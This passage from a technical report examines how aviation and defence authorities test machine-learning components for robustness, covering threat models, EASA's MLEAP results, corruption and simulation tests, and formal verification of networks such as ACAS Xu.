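A result applies to one version of a system in one range of uses, and both change more often in military service than in civil aviation. Crews have long adapted equipment to new tasks. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous system has no operator continuously present to make such adjustments. An autonomous aircraft that relies on satellite navigation may perform well on surveillance flights in a minor conflict but fail in a major one where the enemy jams the signal.

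Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of each new or revised operating state of an autonomous weapon, as the Pentagon's head of operational testing directs, and monitoring for changes in the design or environment that call for new tests. The manual imposes similar duties on a wider range of systems. Programme managers must set criteria for new operational tests after a system enters service, and test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the inputs over time. Evaluators must also consider whether compressing or converting a model for different hardware has affected it.

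Retesting only average performance can miss damage caused by an update. A retrained network might fail on 1.5% of approaches instead of 2% but no longer recognise metal surfaces, which the old version handled well. The February guidebook therefore recommends repeating worst-case tests when a system continues to learn. It also warns that test teams and equipment must remain available after delivery, when a conventional programme might release them.

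The directive's requirement for speed makes thorough testing harder. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram an autonomous weapon's algorithms on new input data, so that they can respond to an enemy's new tactic within days or weeks, but a thorough field test may take months. The manual requires testers to automate as much as possible, which helps them repeat old tests on a new version. Automation helps less with the new tactic, because someone first has to design a realistic test of it.

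### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Distribution shift in military use may differ from civil shift in kind as well as degree, because an opponent chooses the inputs and can make a rare failure common, as with patterns placed on a civil runway. How often a failure occurred in past data therefore does not limit how often it will occur in future. For example, nobody had a reason to build a false dirt strip before the transport aircraft relied on the camera. A camera that works well can make the problem worse, because it becomes more widely used and more worth deceiving.

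This argument is sound for any system that an opponent can observe and influence. It also applies to a civil airliner if someone wants to attack it, so the dividing line is whether the source of the inputs responds to the system. The argument only rules out using past frequencies to forecast how often attacks will occur. Testers can still learn what an opponent would need to succeed.

They do this with a threat model, a written account of what the opponent knows, wants and can do. For the camera, it might assume that the opponent has studied a copy of the network and can lay patterned sheets up to 20 metres across, but cannot alter the software on the aircraft. If A is the set of attacks within those limits and a(x) is the image x after attack a, the quantity of interest is

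R_A(f) = max E[ℓ(f(a(x)), y)], over all a in A

Adversarial risk is the average error under the most damaging permitted attack. It does not account for how often the opponent is likely to attack. The most damaging attack is difficult to find, so testers usually have only a lower bound on the risk, based on the worst attack they have found.

A red team, a group that plays the opponent, searches for that attack. Suppose it designs 12 patterns and flies 50 approaches over each without causing a dangerous error. For any one pattern, testers can then say with 95% confidence that it succeeds on less than about 6% of approaches in those conditions. They cannot apply that figure to other patterns, because the team did not choose its 12 at random from those an enemy might invent. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives the developers something to correct.

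Red-team results can also show how difficult it is to deceive the system. If the team succeeded in two days with some cheap sheets, an enemy could probably do the same. If it failed after three months with full access to the network, an enemy would need more skill, more luck or better equipment to succeed. Adding an independent sensor, such as radar, can make deception harder because the enemy must then deceive both sensors consistently. A commander can use this evidence even without an estimate of how likely an attack is.

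The US documents largely follow this reasoning. The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing to include evasion, in which an attacker deceives the system, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that developers use. Testers must also try interrogation, or querying the system for information, and extraction, which an opponent can use to learn about the system before choosing an attack. The February guidebook repeats a recommendation from the Pentagon's AI office to build a threat model, derive test cases from it and use automated tests to find new weaknesses. But it cautions that threat models usually take considerable expertise and money to build and update.

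An outdated threat model can be misleading. If the opponent acquires a projector that can cover a whole strip, the earlier limit of 20 metres no longer holds, and neither does any conclusion that depended on it. The manual requires programmes to identify the performance measures they will have to re-evaluate as threats change. The evidence therefore shows only that the camera resisted these attacks by a team with this much knowledge and time.

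### The United Kingdom and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in November 2024. The directive applies to the whole ministry and its armed forces, so it is broader than the US manual on testing. It puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, one of which is reliability. Under that principle, systems must perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must review those limits regularly, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context, including a change of mission such as the move from paved runways to dirt strips. The British approach relies heavily on making named people responsible for risk, and each defence organisation has a senior officer or official who answers for its use of AI.

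NATO has agreed principles for AI but not a test procedure. In its 2021 AI strategy, the allies commit to defining explicitly what each AI system will be used for, and to testing its safety, security and robustness in that use throughout its life. The wording closely follows the US principle of reliability, but has "robustness" in place of "effectiveness". In 2024, the allies revised the strategy and called for a shared network of facilities for testing AI.

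The US State Department launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. According to the Department of Defense, 58 states had endorsed it by September 2025, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan but not Russia, China or India. The declaration calls on states to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and, if systems continue to learn in service, to check that critical safety features have not degraded.

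The phrase "well-defined uses" limits how far NATO's principles and the declaration can address distribution shift. A state that defines the camera's use as landing on paved runways in good visibility can satisfy both without testing the camera on a dirt strip. The US manual goes further by requiring tests with out-of-distribution data and attacks on the AI.

### Who carries out and checks the tests

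In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies examined whether the Air Force could test AI under operational conditions and against realistic threats. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, described the Air Force as being in the early stages of adopting modern AI. The committee recommended appointing a senior officer or official to lead the Air Force's work on AI testing. The report predates the manual and both guidebooks, so it describes the Air Force's starting point rather than its current practice.

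The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the most important test programmes and reviews their plans independently of the armed services. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff of 94 by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, and said the reorganisation would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year.

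The manual remains in force after the cuts, and the services' own agencies still carry out the tests. But the manual has no numerical thresholds, so somebody has to judge whether the independent test set is different enough from the training data, whether the threat model is realistic, and whether an update calls for new trials. The Department of Defense requires each programme's test team to include AI experts, but these experts work within the programme. With half the staff, the central office must review fewer of their judgements or review each one less closely.

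## Testing with altered, simulated and rare inputs

EASA and the US Department of Defense leave applicants and programmes to choose most of their robustness tests. The runway camera's developers could test on separate real images, alter those images, render new ones in a simulator, let an algorithm search for failures, or fly the camera. The MLEAP project tried several such methods on aviation components. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the opinions of the consortium that carried out the work and does not commit EASA. The consortium studied three use cases:

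- a speech recogniser that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words;
- a detector that finds dents and lightning strikes in photographs of an aircraft's skin, with a target of 95% accuracy;
- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which 45 small networks have to reproduce large tables of precomputed advice.

The consortium takes its test procedure from ISO/IEC. Testers state the robustness goal and the measure, write a protocol, run the tests, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the network has met the goal. If it has not, they go back to the step that was deficient. Finding test data can be the hardest part. For example, developers of a model that predicts equipment failures may have few failures to test it on because other safeguards prevent them.

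### Unfamiliar places, seasons and cameras

Testing usually starts with an independent test set. An authority can accept the result as an estimate of the network's average performance across the mix of conditions in the set, but not of its performance in conditions the set lacks.

The result of even this simple test depends on the lighting and on how closely a detection must match the real dent. On 522 images containing 193 dents, the damage detector scored 61.91% for average precision, which combines the share of its reports that are real dents with the share of real dents that it reports. It scored 69.28% on dents lit by an LED lamp and 54.53% on dents in ambient light. A detection counted if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by their combined area, met a threshold. The score stayed the same for thresholds up to 0.8 but fell to 1.17% at 0.9. A runway camera's score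 could depend on its pixel limit in the same way.

The consortium also tried newer detectors, the best of which scored 89.2% on dents. That result may not be independent, because it comes from a set of 1,044 images, the same size as the validation set in slides on the project from EASA (2024). For lightning strikes, the final report counts a precision of 98.9% as reaching the target, although the detector missed eight of the 13 strikes in six images.

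In a held-out test, developers exclude a whole group of data from training, such as one airport, one season or one type of camera, and then test the network on that group alone. The speech recognisers went through a test of this kind. Its measure was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the length of the sentence. The Airbus recordings came from French airports. The recordings in ATCO2, an open data set, came from other airports and included accents such as Czech, German and Australian.

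| Recogniser | WER, Airbus recordings | WER, ATCO2 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus's own, trained on Airbus recordings | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| Open-source model A, trained on real and simulated exchanges | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Open-source model B, trained on real exchanges only | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| Model A after further training on Airbus recordings | 15.13% | 28.75% |
| Model B after further training on Airbus recordings | 14.76% | 29.85% |

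Airbus's recogniser nearly met the 10% target on recordings like those it had learned from, but got about nine words in ten wrong on other recordings. The consortium attributes the difference to accents, recording equipment, the type of model, and unfamiliar names of airports and airlines. All the features of the recordings changed at once, so the test cannot separate their effects. The runway camera's developers could separate the effects of camera and airport by testing the original camera at new airports and a new camera at the original airports.

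Developers could also repeat the test for each of their 40 airports by training 40 networks, each with a different airport left out. Suppose the failure rate is 1% at 38 airports and 30% at the other two. The average of about 2.5% might look tolerable, but if the 40 airports are a fair sample, an airline that adds a destination has a 5% chance of the camera failing on about 30% of approaches there. An authority should therefore ask for the result at each airport as well as the average. If 40 rounds of training cost too much, developers can keep a few airports out of training permanently, although this gives a much rougher estimate.

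### Corruption in graded steps

A corruption test alters real images by known amounts. Testers choose a change that could occur in service, such as noise, blur, fog or stronger light, apply it to every test image at increasing severity, and plot performance against severity. They must still know the right answer for each altered image. Noise leaves the runway's corners where they were, while mirroring the image moves them to mirrored positions. Some changes are pointless, such as turning the image upside down, because a fixed camera on an airliner should never see the sky at the bottom of its image. Where the curve falls below the required performance, an expert examines some of the altered images and judges whether they are still realistic.

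The consortium tested the damage detector in this way on the 522 dent images, at severity levels from 0 to 9. Under blur without movement, the score for dents in ambient light did not hold up at most levels, while the score for lamp-lit dents dropped sharply, then settled at around 30%. Neither score held up under horizontal blur, vertical blur or brightening. Under random noise, the score for lamp-lit dents held up a little longer as severity increased.

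These curves are hard to turn into a pass or a fail. Even the mildest motion blur was substantial, because each level smeared the image by a further 10 pixels and a typical dent was only 40 to 50 pixels across. The project's slides describe the required conditions as "acceptable lighting and blur", and without numerical limits for "acceptable", nobody can tell how much of the loss falls inside the ODD.

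For the speech test, the consortium shortened 3,595 recordings in steps of 5% to imitate faster speech. Airbus's recogniser and an open-source model both performed relatively well until the recordings were a quarter shorter, after which Airbus's got worse more quickly. The consortium then tested speed and accent together. At normal speed, Airbus's recogniser had average error rates of about 91% for German speakers, 88% for Swiss-German speakers and 90% for Swiss-French speakers. Higher speed could not raise these rates much, so a nearly flat error curve for these speakers is not evidence of robustness to faster speech.

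### A haze test for the runway camera

For the runway camera, the developers would go through the ODD and the camera's own faults and pick a corruption for each: haze for visibility, glare for low sun, blur for vibration, and noise for the sensor. Haze makes a good worked example because physics supplies a scale. If a point at distance d has brightness I in clear air, its brightness in haze is approximately

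I′ = I · e^(−3d/V) + A · (1 − e^(−3d/V))

where V is the visibility and A is the brightness of the haze itself. At d = V, about 5% of the original contrast remains, which matches the usual meteorological definition of visibility.

The testers use 1,000 clear-air approaches to airports absent from the training data and take one image from each, at a distance of two kilometres. They choose four visibilities inside the ODD, whose lower limit is 3 km, and two outside it. Before running the test, they define an answer as accurate if the corners are within the three-pixel limit derived earlier from the landing. They also set the pass criterion in advance. Inside the ODD, at least 980 answers must be accurate and at most five may be false positions. Outside it, the camera need not find the runway, but the limit of five false positions still applies. The figures in the table are illustrative.

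| Visibility | Contrast left at 2 km | Accurate | No position | False position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 74% | 997 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 km | 55% | 996 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 km | 30% | 992 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 km | 14% | 982 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 km (outside the ODD) | 5% | 894 | 55 | 51 |
| 1 km (outside the ODD) | 0.2% | 3 | 993 | 4 |

The network fails at 3 km because it gives nine false positions, more than the permitted five, although it is accurate often enough. An accuracy curve alone would not have shown this. Outside the ODD, the network passes at 1 km because it almost always outputs no position, but fails badly at 2 km, where the images still contain just enough detail for it to output a guess. Intermediate haze is therefore the most dangerous, and testing only the thickest haze would have missed this. Testing more levels between 3 km and 1 km would show how wide the dangerous band is.

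The developers should next look at the nine images. If seven show pale concrete runways, training the network on additional hazy images of such runways may fix the fault, and the developers would then need new images to test the retrained network. They could also raise the minimum visibility to 5 km, provided the system can recognise thicker haze in flight.

If the network had passed, an authority could have accepted that it tolerates uniform haze, down to 3 km visibility, on runways like these. Real haze is often layered, and it spreads runway lights into halos that the formula does not model. Some real approaches in haze would be needed to confirm the curve.

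### From listed changes to unlisted ones

Suppose the camera eventually passes its tests with haze, glare, blur and noise. Its developers might infer that it will also cope with insects on the lens, which nobody tested. That inference assumes either that insects affect the image in much the same way as one of the tested changes, or that the network has learned something general, such as the shape of a runway, which it can still recognise under many different changes.

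The speech results provide some evidence of general learning. Further training on French recordings also reduced the open-source models' errors on recordings from elsewhere, in one case from 45.54% to 28.75%. But controllers use many of the same phrases everywhere, so the models may just have learned more of the shared vocabulary.

The same use case provides stronger evidence against the inference. Airbus's recogniser coped fairly well with speech that was a quarter faster but failed almost completely at unfamiliar airports. It and the open-source model performed similarly at moderate speeds, so a tester who relied on that comparison would have missed a difference of at least 45 percentage points between them on the ATCO2 recordings.

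A small experiment in EASA's slides supports this. The consortium trained an image classifier on photographs of clothing and on copies rotated by up to 10 degrees. The copies made the classifier more stable under small rotations and shifts, but added noise still harmed it, as it did a classifier trained without them. The consortium concluded that the copies had little effect on robustness to noise.

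Developers can test the inference on their own network by keeping one corruption, such as haze, out of all training and tuning, then measuring how well a network prepared for the other corruptions handles it. They repeat this for each corruption in turn. Consistent success would make the inference more plausible but would not prove it, because testers can leave out only changes they have already thought of, and nobody had thought to list the insects. An authority should credit a corruption test for the change and range it covers, and use held-out airports and real flights as evidence about the rest.

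### Simulated scenes and how to validate them

A simulator renders each image from a digital model of the runway, the surroundings, the atmosphere and the camera. Testers can put the sun 5° above a wet runway, move only the sun, and compare the results. They know the true position of every runway corner, and they can simulate approaches that would be too dangerous to fly.

To carry a result over to reality, they have to assume that the network makes about the same errors on rendered images as on real ones in the same condition c:

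|r_real(c) − r_sim(c)| ≤ η

If the simulated failure rate is 0.4% and the real rate exceeds it by at most η = 0.3 percentage points, the real rate is at most 0.7%. The hard part is establishing η. It is not enough for the simulated images to look realistic to a pilot, because a network may depend on fine texture that the rendering leaves out or on sharp edges that only the rendering has.

The most direct validation of a simulator uses pairs of real and rendered images. Engineers fly real approaches and record the aircraft's position, the time and the weather. They then render the same views, run the same network on both versions and compare the errors pair by pair. Suppose the network fails on 20 of 1,000 real images and on 20 of the rendered ones. If 16 pairs fail in both versions, the simulator is a useful guide to where the network goes wrong. If only one pair does, the failures almost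 certainly have different causes and the matching rates are a coincidence. Engineers should also check conditions that they did not use to adjust the simulator, since one tuned to match clear days may still get haze wrong.

Simulation is most valuable for conditions that nobody has flown in, and no pairs exist for those. For snow with low sun, for example, engineers have to extrapolate η. They can support the extrapolation by validating parts of the simulation separately. Astronomy gives the position of the sun, and laboratory measurements can show how wet asphalt reflects light. Engineers still have to rely partly on judgement about how those parts combine in an image.

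In the speech use case, open-source model A, whose training included simulated exchanges, had an error rate about nine percentage points higher than model B's on both sets of real recordings. The consortium notes that the simulated recordings contain almost no noise. This is a single comparison and concerns training rather than testing, but a test on recordings cleaner than real ones would also be too easy. Simulation is more reliable for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are a few numbers such as distance, speed and angle. A simulator can compute these from the motion of two aircraft without reproducing how anything looks.

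When the camera fails in a simulated scene, engineers can often find or stage a similar real scene to check whether the failure is genuine, but they cannot check a million simulated successes this way. An authority can therefore readily accept simulation as a way of finding faults, but should accept a simulated success rate only for conditions in which real scenes paired with simulated ones support it.

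### Letting an algorithm search for failures

A test set contains whatever its authors collected, and most of it will be easy for a good network. A search algorithm instead uses each result to choose a harder input. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, does this for events that unfold over time. The test runs in a simulator. At each step t, the algorithm chooses a disturbance dₜ, such as a gust, a patch of glare or an error in the image. It looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure:

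maximise Σₜ log p(dₜ | sₜ), subject to the approach ending in failure

Here sₜ is the state of the aircraft and the scene, and p is the probability of the disturbance in that state. Testers usually also reward the algorithm for getting close to a failure, so that it can learn before it finds one.

Suppose a single gust with a probability of one in ten million can push the aircraft off course. Four seconds of weak glare, each second with a probability of one in 20, can cause the same failure. The glare sequence has a probability of (1/20)⁴, or one in 160,000, so it is about 60 times as likely as the gust. Random simulation would need about 160,000 attempts to produce it once. A good search may find it in far fewer, and engineers then know to address the glare first.

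The accuracy of the ranking is limited by the accuracy of the probabilities and the simulator. The algorithm may also converge on one failure and miss a more likely one that occurs in a different way. It outputs a list of failures, and estimating a failure rate from such a search requires further statistical analysis.

EASA's report also reviews search tools that work on single images. DeepXplore looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. The images do not need to be labelled first, but DeepXplore misses mistakes that all the networks share. DeepTest alters images, for example by adding fog or changing the contrast, to try to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons that respond strongly to at least one test input. High coverage may help testers find unusual behaviour, but it does not measure safety.

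As with a red team's attacks, an authority can treat a failure found by the search as proof of a weakness, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds no failures may just have been poor. The developers could strengthen the evidence from such a search by planting faults. For example, they might train a copy of the network to fail when the sun is between 13° and 15°, then check whether the search finds that fault within the same computing time.

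### Flight trials

A flight trial tests the network with the actual lens, sensor, vibration and processor together. Engineers record the aircraft's position with a precise satellite receiver, calculate where the surveyed corners of the runway should appear in each image, and compare these points with the network's output. A test aircraft that makes six approaches an hour needs about 170 hours for 1,000 approaches. Cameras on 20 airliners that each land four times a day would record about 29,000 approaches in a year. The pilots would not see the network's output, so its errors would do no harm.

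Those airliners would repeatedly visit the same airports, mostly in ordinary weather and close to the correct path. An authority can accept the trial as evidence about the complete system in the conditions flown, but it would provide little evidence about rare conditions, no matter how much the airliners flew.

In EASA's *MLEAP Final report*, the consortium classes field trials as empirical methods and suggests them for low-criticality applications, because they treat the system as a black box and give less confidence than statistics or proofs. That is fair if a trial is the only evidence. For the runway camera, however, the haze formula and the simulator both need to be validated against real approaches, so a critical application needs flight trials too.

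### Which methods proved practicable

The consortium matched methods to three of EASA's objectives, and EASA's slides grade how hard each objective may be to meet.

| Objective | Recommended method | Risk of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | Statistical: retrain with parts of the data removed | High |
| LM-12, stability of the trained model | Formal, meaning mathematical proof | Low |
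| LM-13, robustness in adverse conditions | Statistical, plus scenarios devised by experts | Medium |

Computing time was the obstacle to meeting LM-11. The graphics processor had too little memory to train the consortium's speech models, and the consortium estimated that one training run on the project server's main processor would take 2,000 days. A smaller model took 10 hours to train on the graphics processor but got nearly every word wrong. The final report concludes that LM-11 can be almost impossible to meet without powerful equipment, and that an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers or an equivalent system. The summary more optimistically calls EASA's stability and robustness requirements "indeed applicable", but the final report is the better guide for large networks.

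Retraining was feasible for the damage detector because the consortium repeated only a short final stage of training. The result for dents in ambient light stayed near 55% even after it removed more than 60% of the images used in that stage. The consortium suggests that the detector may not have needed so many images. The removed images may also have closely resembled the rest, in which case the developers need more varied images instead of fewer.

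The project also tried to calculate the generalisation bounds that EASA requests. The bounds were too loose to guarantee anything for the large speech and image networks, and were tight only for small networks with a great deal of data.

Attempts to prove stability had mixed results. The consortium tried to prove that a classifier for recognising craters in photographs would give the same answer if every pixel changed by up to one brightness level. One method of proof succeeded for 1,129 of 1,312 images and another for 1,212. For changes of up to two levels, they succeeded for only 72 and 157. The slides do not establish whether the classifier or the method of proof caused the failures, since a failed proof does not show that the answer would change. For ACAS Xu, which has few inputs, a tool proved seven of ten safety properties and found inputs that violated the other three.

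Numalis, one of the three partners, sells Saimple, a proof tool that the project used and the final report recommends by name, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation. The crater results, from the same project, help balance the recommendation because they show how quickly the proofs reached their limits.

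## Proving properties over whole regions of inputs

Corruption tests and searches check images one at a time. Each successful proof for the MLEAP project's crater classifier covered every image within a small distance of a photograph. Such a proof can rule out failures within that region that no tester has thought of.

### Local robustness

Take one input x. A network f is locally robust at x, with radius r and tolerance ε, if

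‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∞ ≤ ε, for every x′

The symbol ∞ means the distance is the largest change in any single value. This requirement is the stability formula applied at one input. For networks that choose among labels, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead requires every x′ within the radius to receive the same label as x.

For the runway camera, r might be two brightness levels and ε one pixel. Each of the 786,432 numbers in an image can then take five values, so the number of images in the region has about 550,000 digits. If the inputs are real numbers, such as speeds and angles, the region contains infinitely many inputs. Testing a billion samples would leave almost all of the region untested. A proof instead uses the network's formula to cover the whole region, much as algebra shows that x² + 1 is at least 1 for every real x.

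Most of the arithmetic in a network is weighted sums, which are easy to reason about. The steps between the sums are harder. The most common of these steps, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

At x = (5, 5) the output y is 10. Suppose the requirement is that y changes by at most 3 when each input changes by at most 1. Then y must stay between 7 and 13 whenever both inputs are between 4 and 6.

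Interval propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 8 and 12, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at least 8 − 2 = 6 and at most 12 − 0 = 12. The upper bound is good enough, but the lower one is below 7, so the method fails to prove the property.

The property still holds. The bound of 6 combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 6. No single input can meet both conditions, but the method treats the two intervals as independent. It computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. In a network with many layers, this excess tends to grow from one layer to the next.

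A tighter over-approximation keeps track of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the function max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Using that line as an upper limit for h₂ gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 4, where it equals 7. That proves the property, with nothing to spare.

An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is active and y = 2x₂. Otherwise that unit is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y is at least 8, which is the true minimum. It can also help to split the input square into four smaller squares and run plain interval propagation on each. The lowest bound is then 7, which is again just enough.

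Exact methods always reach an answer in principle, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Their tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property and proves the property if none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input and correcting the mismatch as the search proceeds. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after five such corrections. In their experiments, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

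### Collision avoidance as the first aerospace case

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes and replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and both speeds. It scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters but had not examined the inputs that lay between the simulated ones.

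| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
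| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | Reached the time limit |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | All proved | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

In refuting the property about "weak left", Reluplex found a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

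The researchers also checked local robustness at five input points of one network. For one of these points, they proved robustness within a radius of 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05. For another, they proved it at every radius they tried, but the proof time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to four hours at 0.1. Larger regions leave more ReLUs undecided, so there are more cases to check.

ACAS Xu suits proof unusually well because it has few inputs and a table that gives the right answer throughout its domain. No such table exists for runway images. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study that checked whether network and table agree over continuous regions. That study's researchers fixed both speeds, set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes. They tried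 a fast over-approximation on each box, then exact solvers on the undecided ones, and stored table entries for any box that still lacked a proof. Christensen and colleagues instead compare network and table at every point of a grid, which is simpler but proves nothing about the inputs between those points.

### What the tools can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared proof tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve.

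The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds, like the one in the hand calculation, with splitting into cases. It runs on graphics processors. A selection of its results gives an idea of the range:

| Networks | Adjustable values | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
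| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, an older photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which use more complicated steps than ReLUs, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but were much harder for the tool. Difficulty also depends on the choice of questions. Some of the VGG-16 questions change only a single pixel, while the people who set the transformer problems had removed most of the questions that were easy to prove or refute.

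A network for the runway camera could well have a few million adjustable values, which is within the range of these tools, but its images are over 80 times larger than the small photographs in the table. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, supplied one network with 1.2 million inputs, and four tools refuted all six of its properties. One bad input is enough to refute a property, so this result shows that tools can find counterexamples at this scale, but not that they can complete a proof.

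Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this reduces its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen used a recent method of this kind to train image classifiers for one problem set. One network correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the photographs, a tool could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to two levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An aircraft manufacturer would be unlikely to accept such a loss of ordinary accuracy for protection against changes that a pilot would barely notice.

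The tools make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for the one in last place, whose author blames a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. False claims of proof are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because running the network can check only the counterexamples. One tool claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. This may be correct, but the organisers could not easily have detected an error, because few of those properties had a known counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. An aviation authority should want such proofs before relying on any of these tools.

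### A statistical guarantee for larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee but works with networks of any size. Suppose the runway camera has to report whether a runway is in view. The system makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to every copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the majority answer. If p is the probability that a noisy copy gives that answer, and p exceeds one half, the majority answer stays the same for every image within the distance

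r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula is exact, but developers have to estimate p from a sample. If the model gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. If σ is ten brightness levels, r is about 32 levels.

This is less generous than it sounds, because the distance is now the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A single value could change by 32 levels, but a change spread evenly over the whole image could be at most 0.036 levels per value. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the aircraft would have to run the network many times for each image. The 99.9% is the confidence in the calculation for one image, not the share of flights that are safe.

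### Proofs in aviation and standards

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report on how proof could support approval. Its use case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals.

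Collins gave the competition three networks for this task, with three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift steadily, so that a worsening part does not appear to gain life. "If-then" properties fix a range for the estimate when the readings lie in given ranges. In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and refuting it in 17. The refutations do not necessarily reveal defects, because a script generated many of the properties around randomly chosen readings and a 40% sensor error is large. Even so, the properties are useful because a maintenance engineer can say in advance what the right behaviour is.

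The ISO/IEC 24029 series treats proof as one method among several. Part 1 is the 2021 overview of robustness assessment, and the draft on statistical testing is intended to join the series. Part 2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, describes how to define a domain, choose a property, select a suitable technique and use the results throughout a system's life. Besides stability and sensitivity, its properties include relevance (whether the output depends on appropriate parts of the input) and reachability (whether the network can ever produce a given output). The standard sets no radius or pass mark, so an applicant who follows it still has to justify both.

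Authorities already accept proofs for conventional software. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets applicants use formal methods as verification evidence. EASA's position on learned components is less certain, because LM-12, its objective on the stability of the trained model, does not require a proof, although the MLEAP project recommended one. An applicant can therefore reasonably offer a proof as evidence of stability under small disturbances, but should agree with EASA beforehand how much testing it replaces, which would not include the tests in snow or at new airports.

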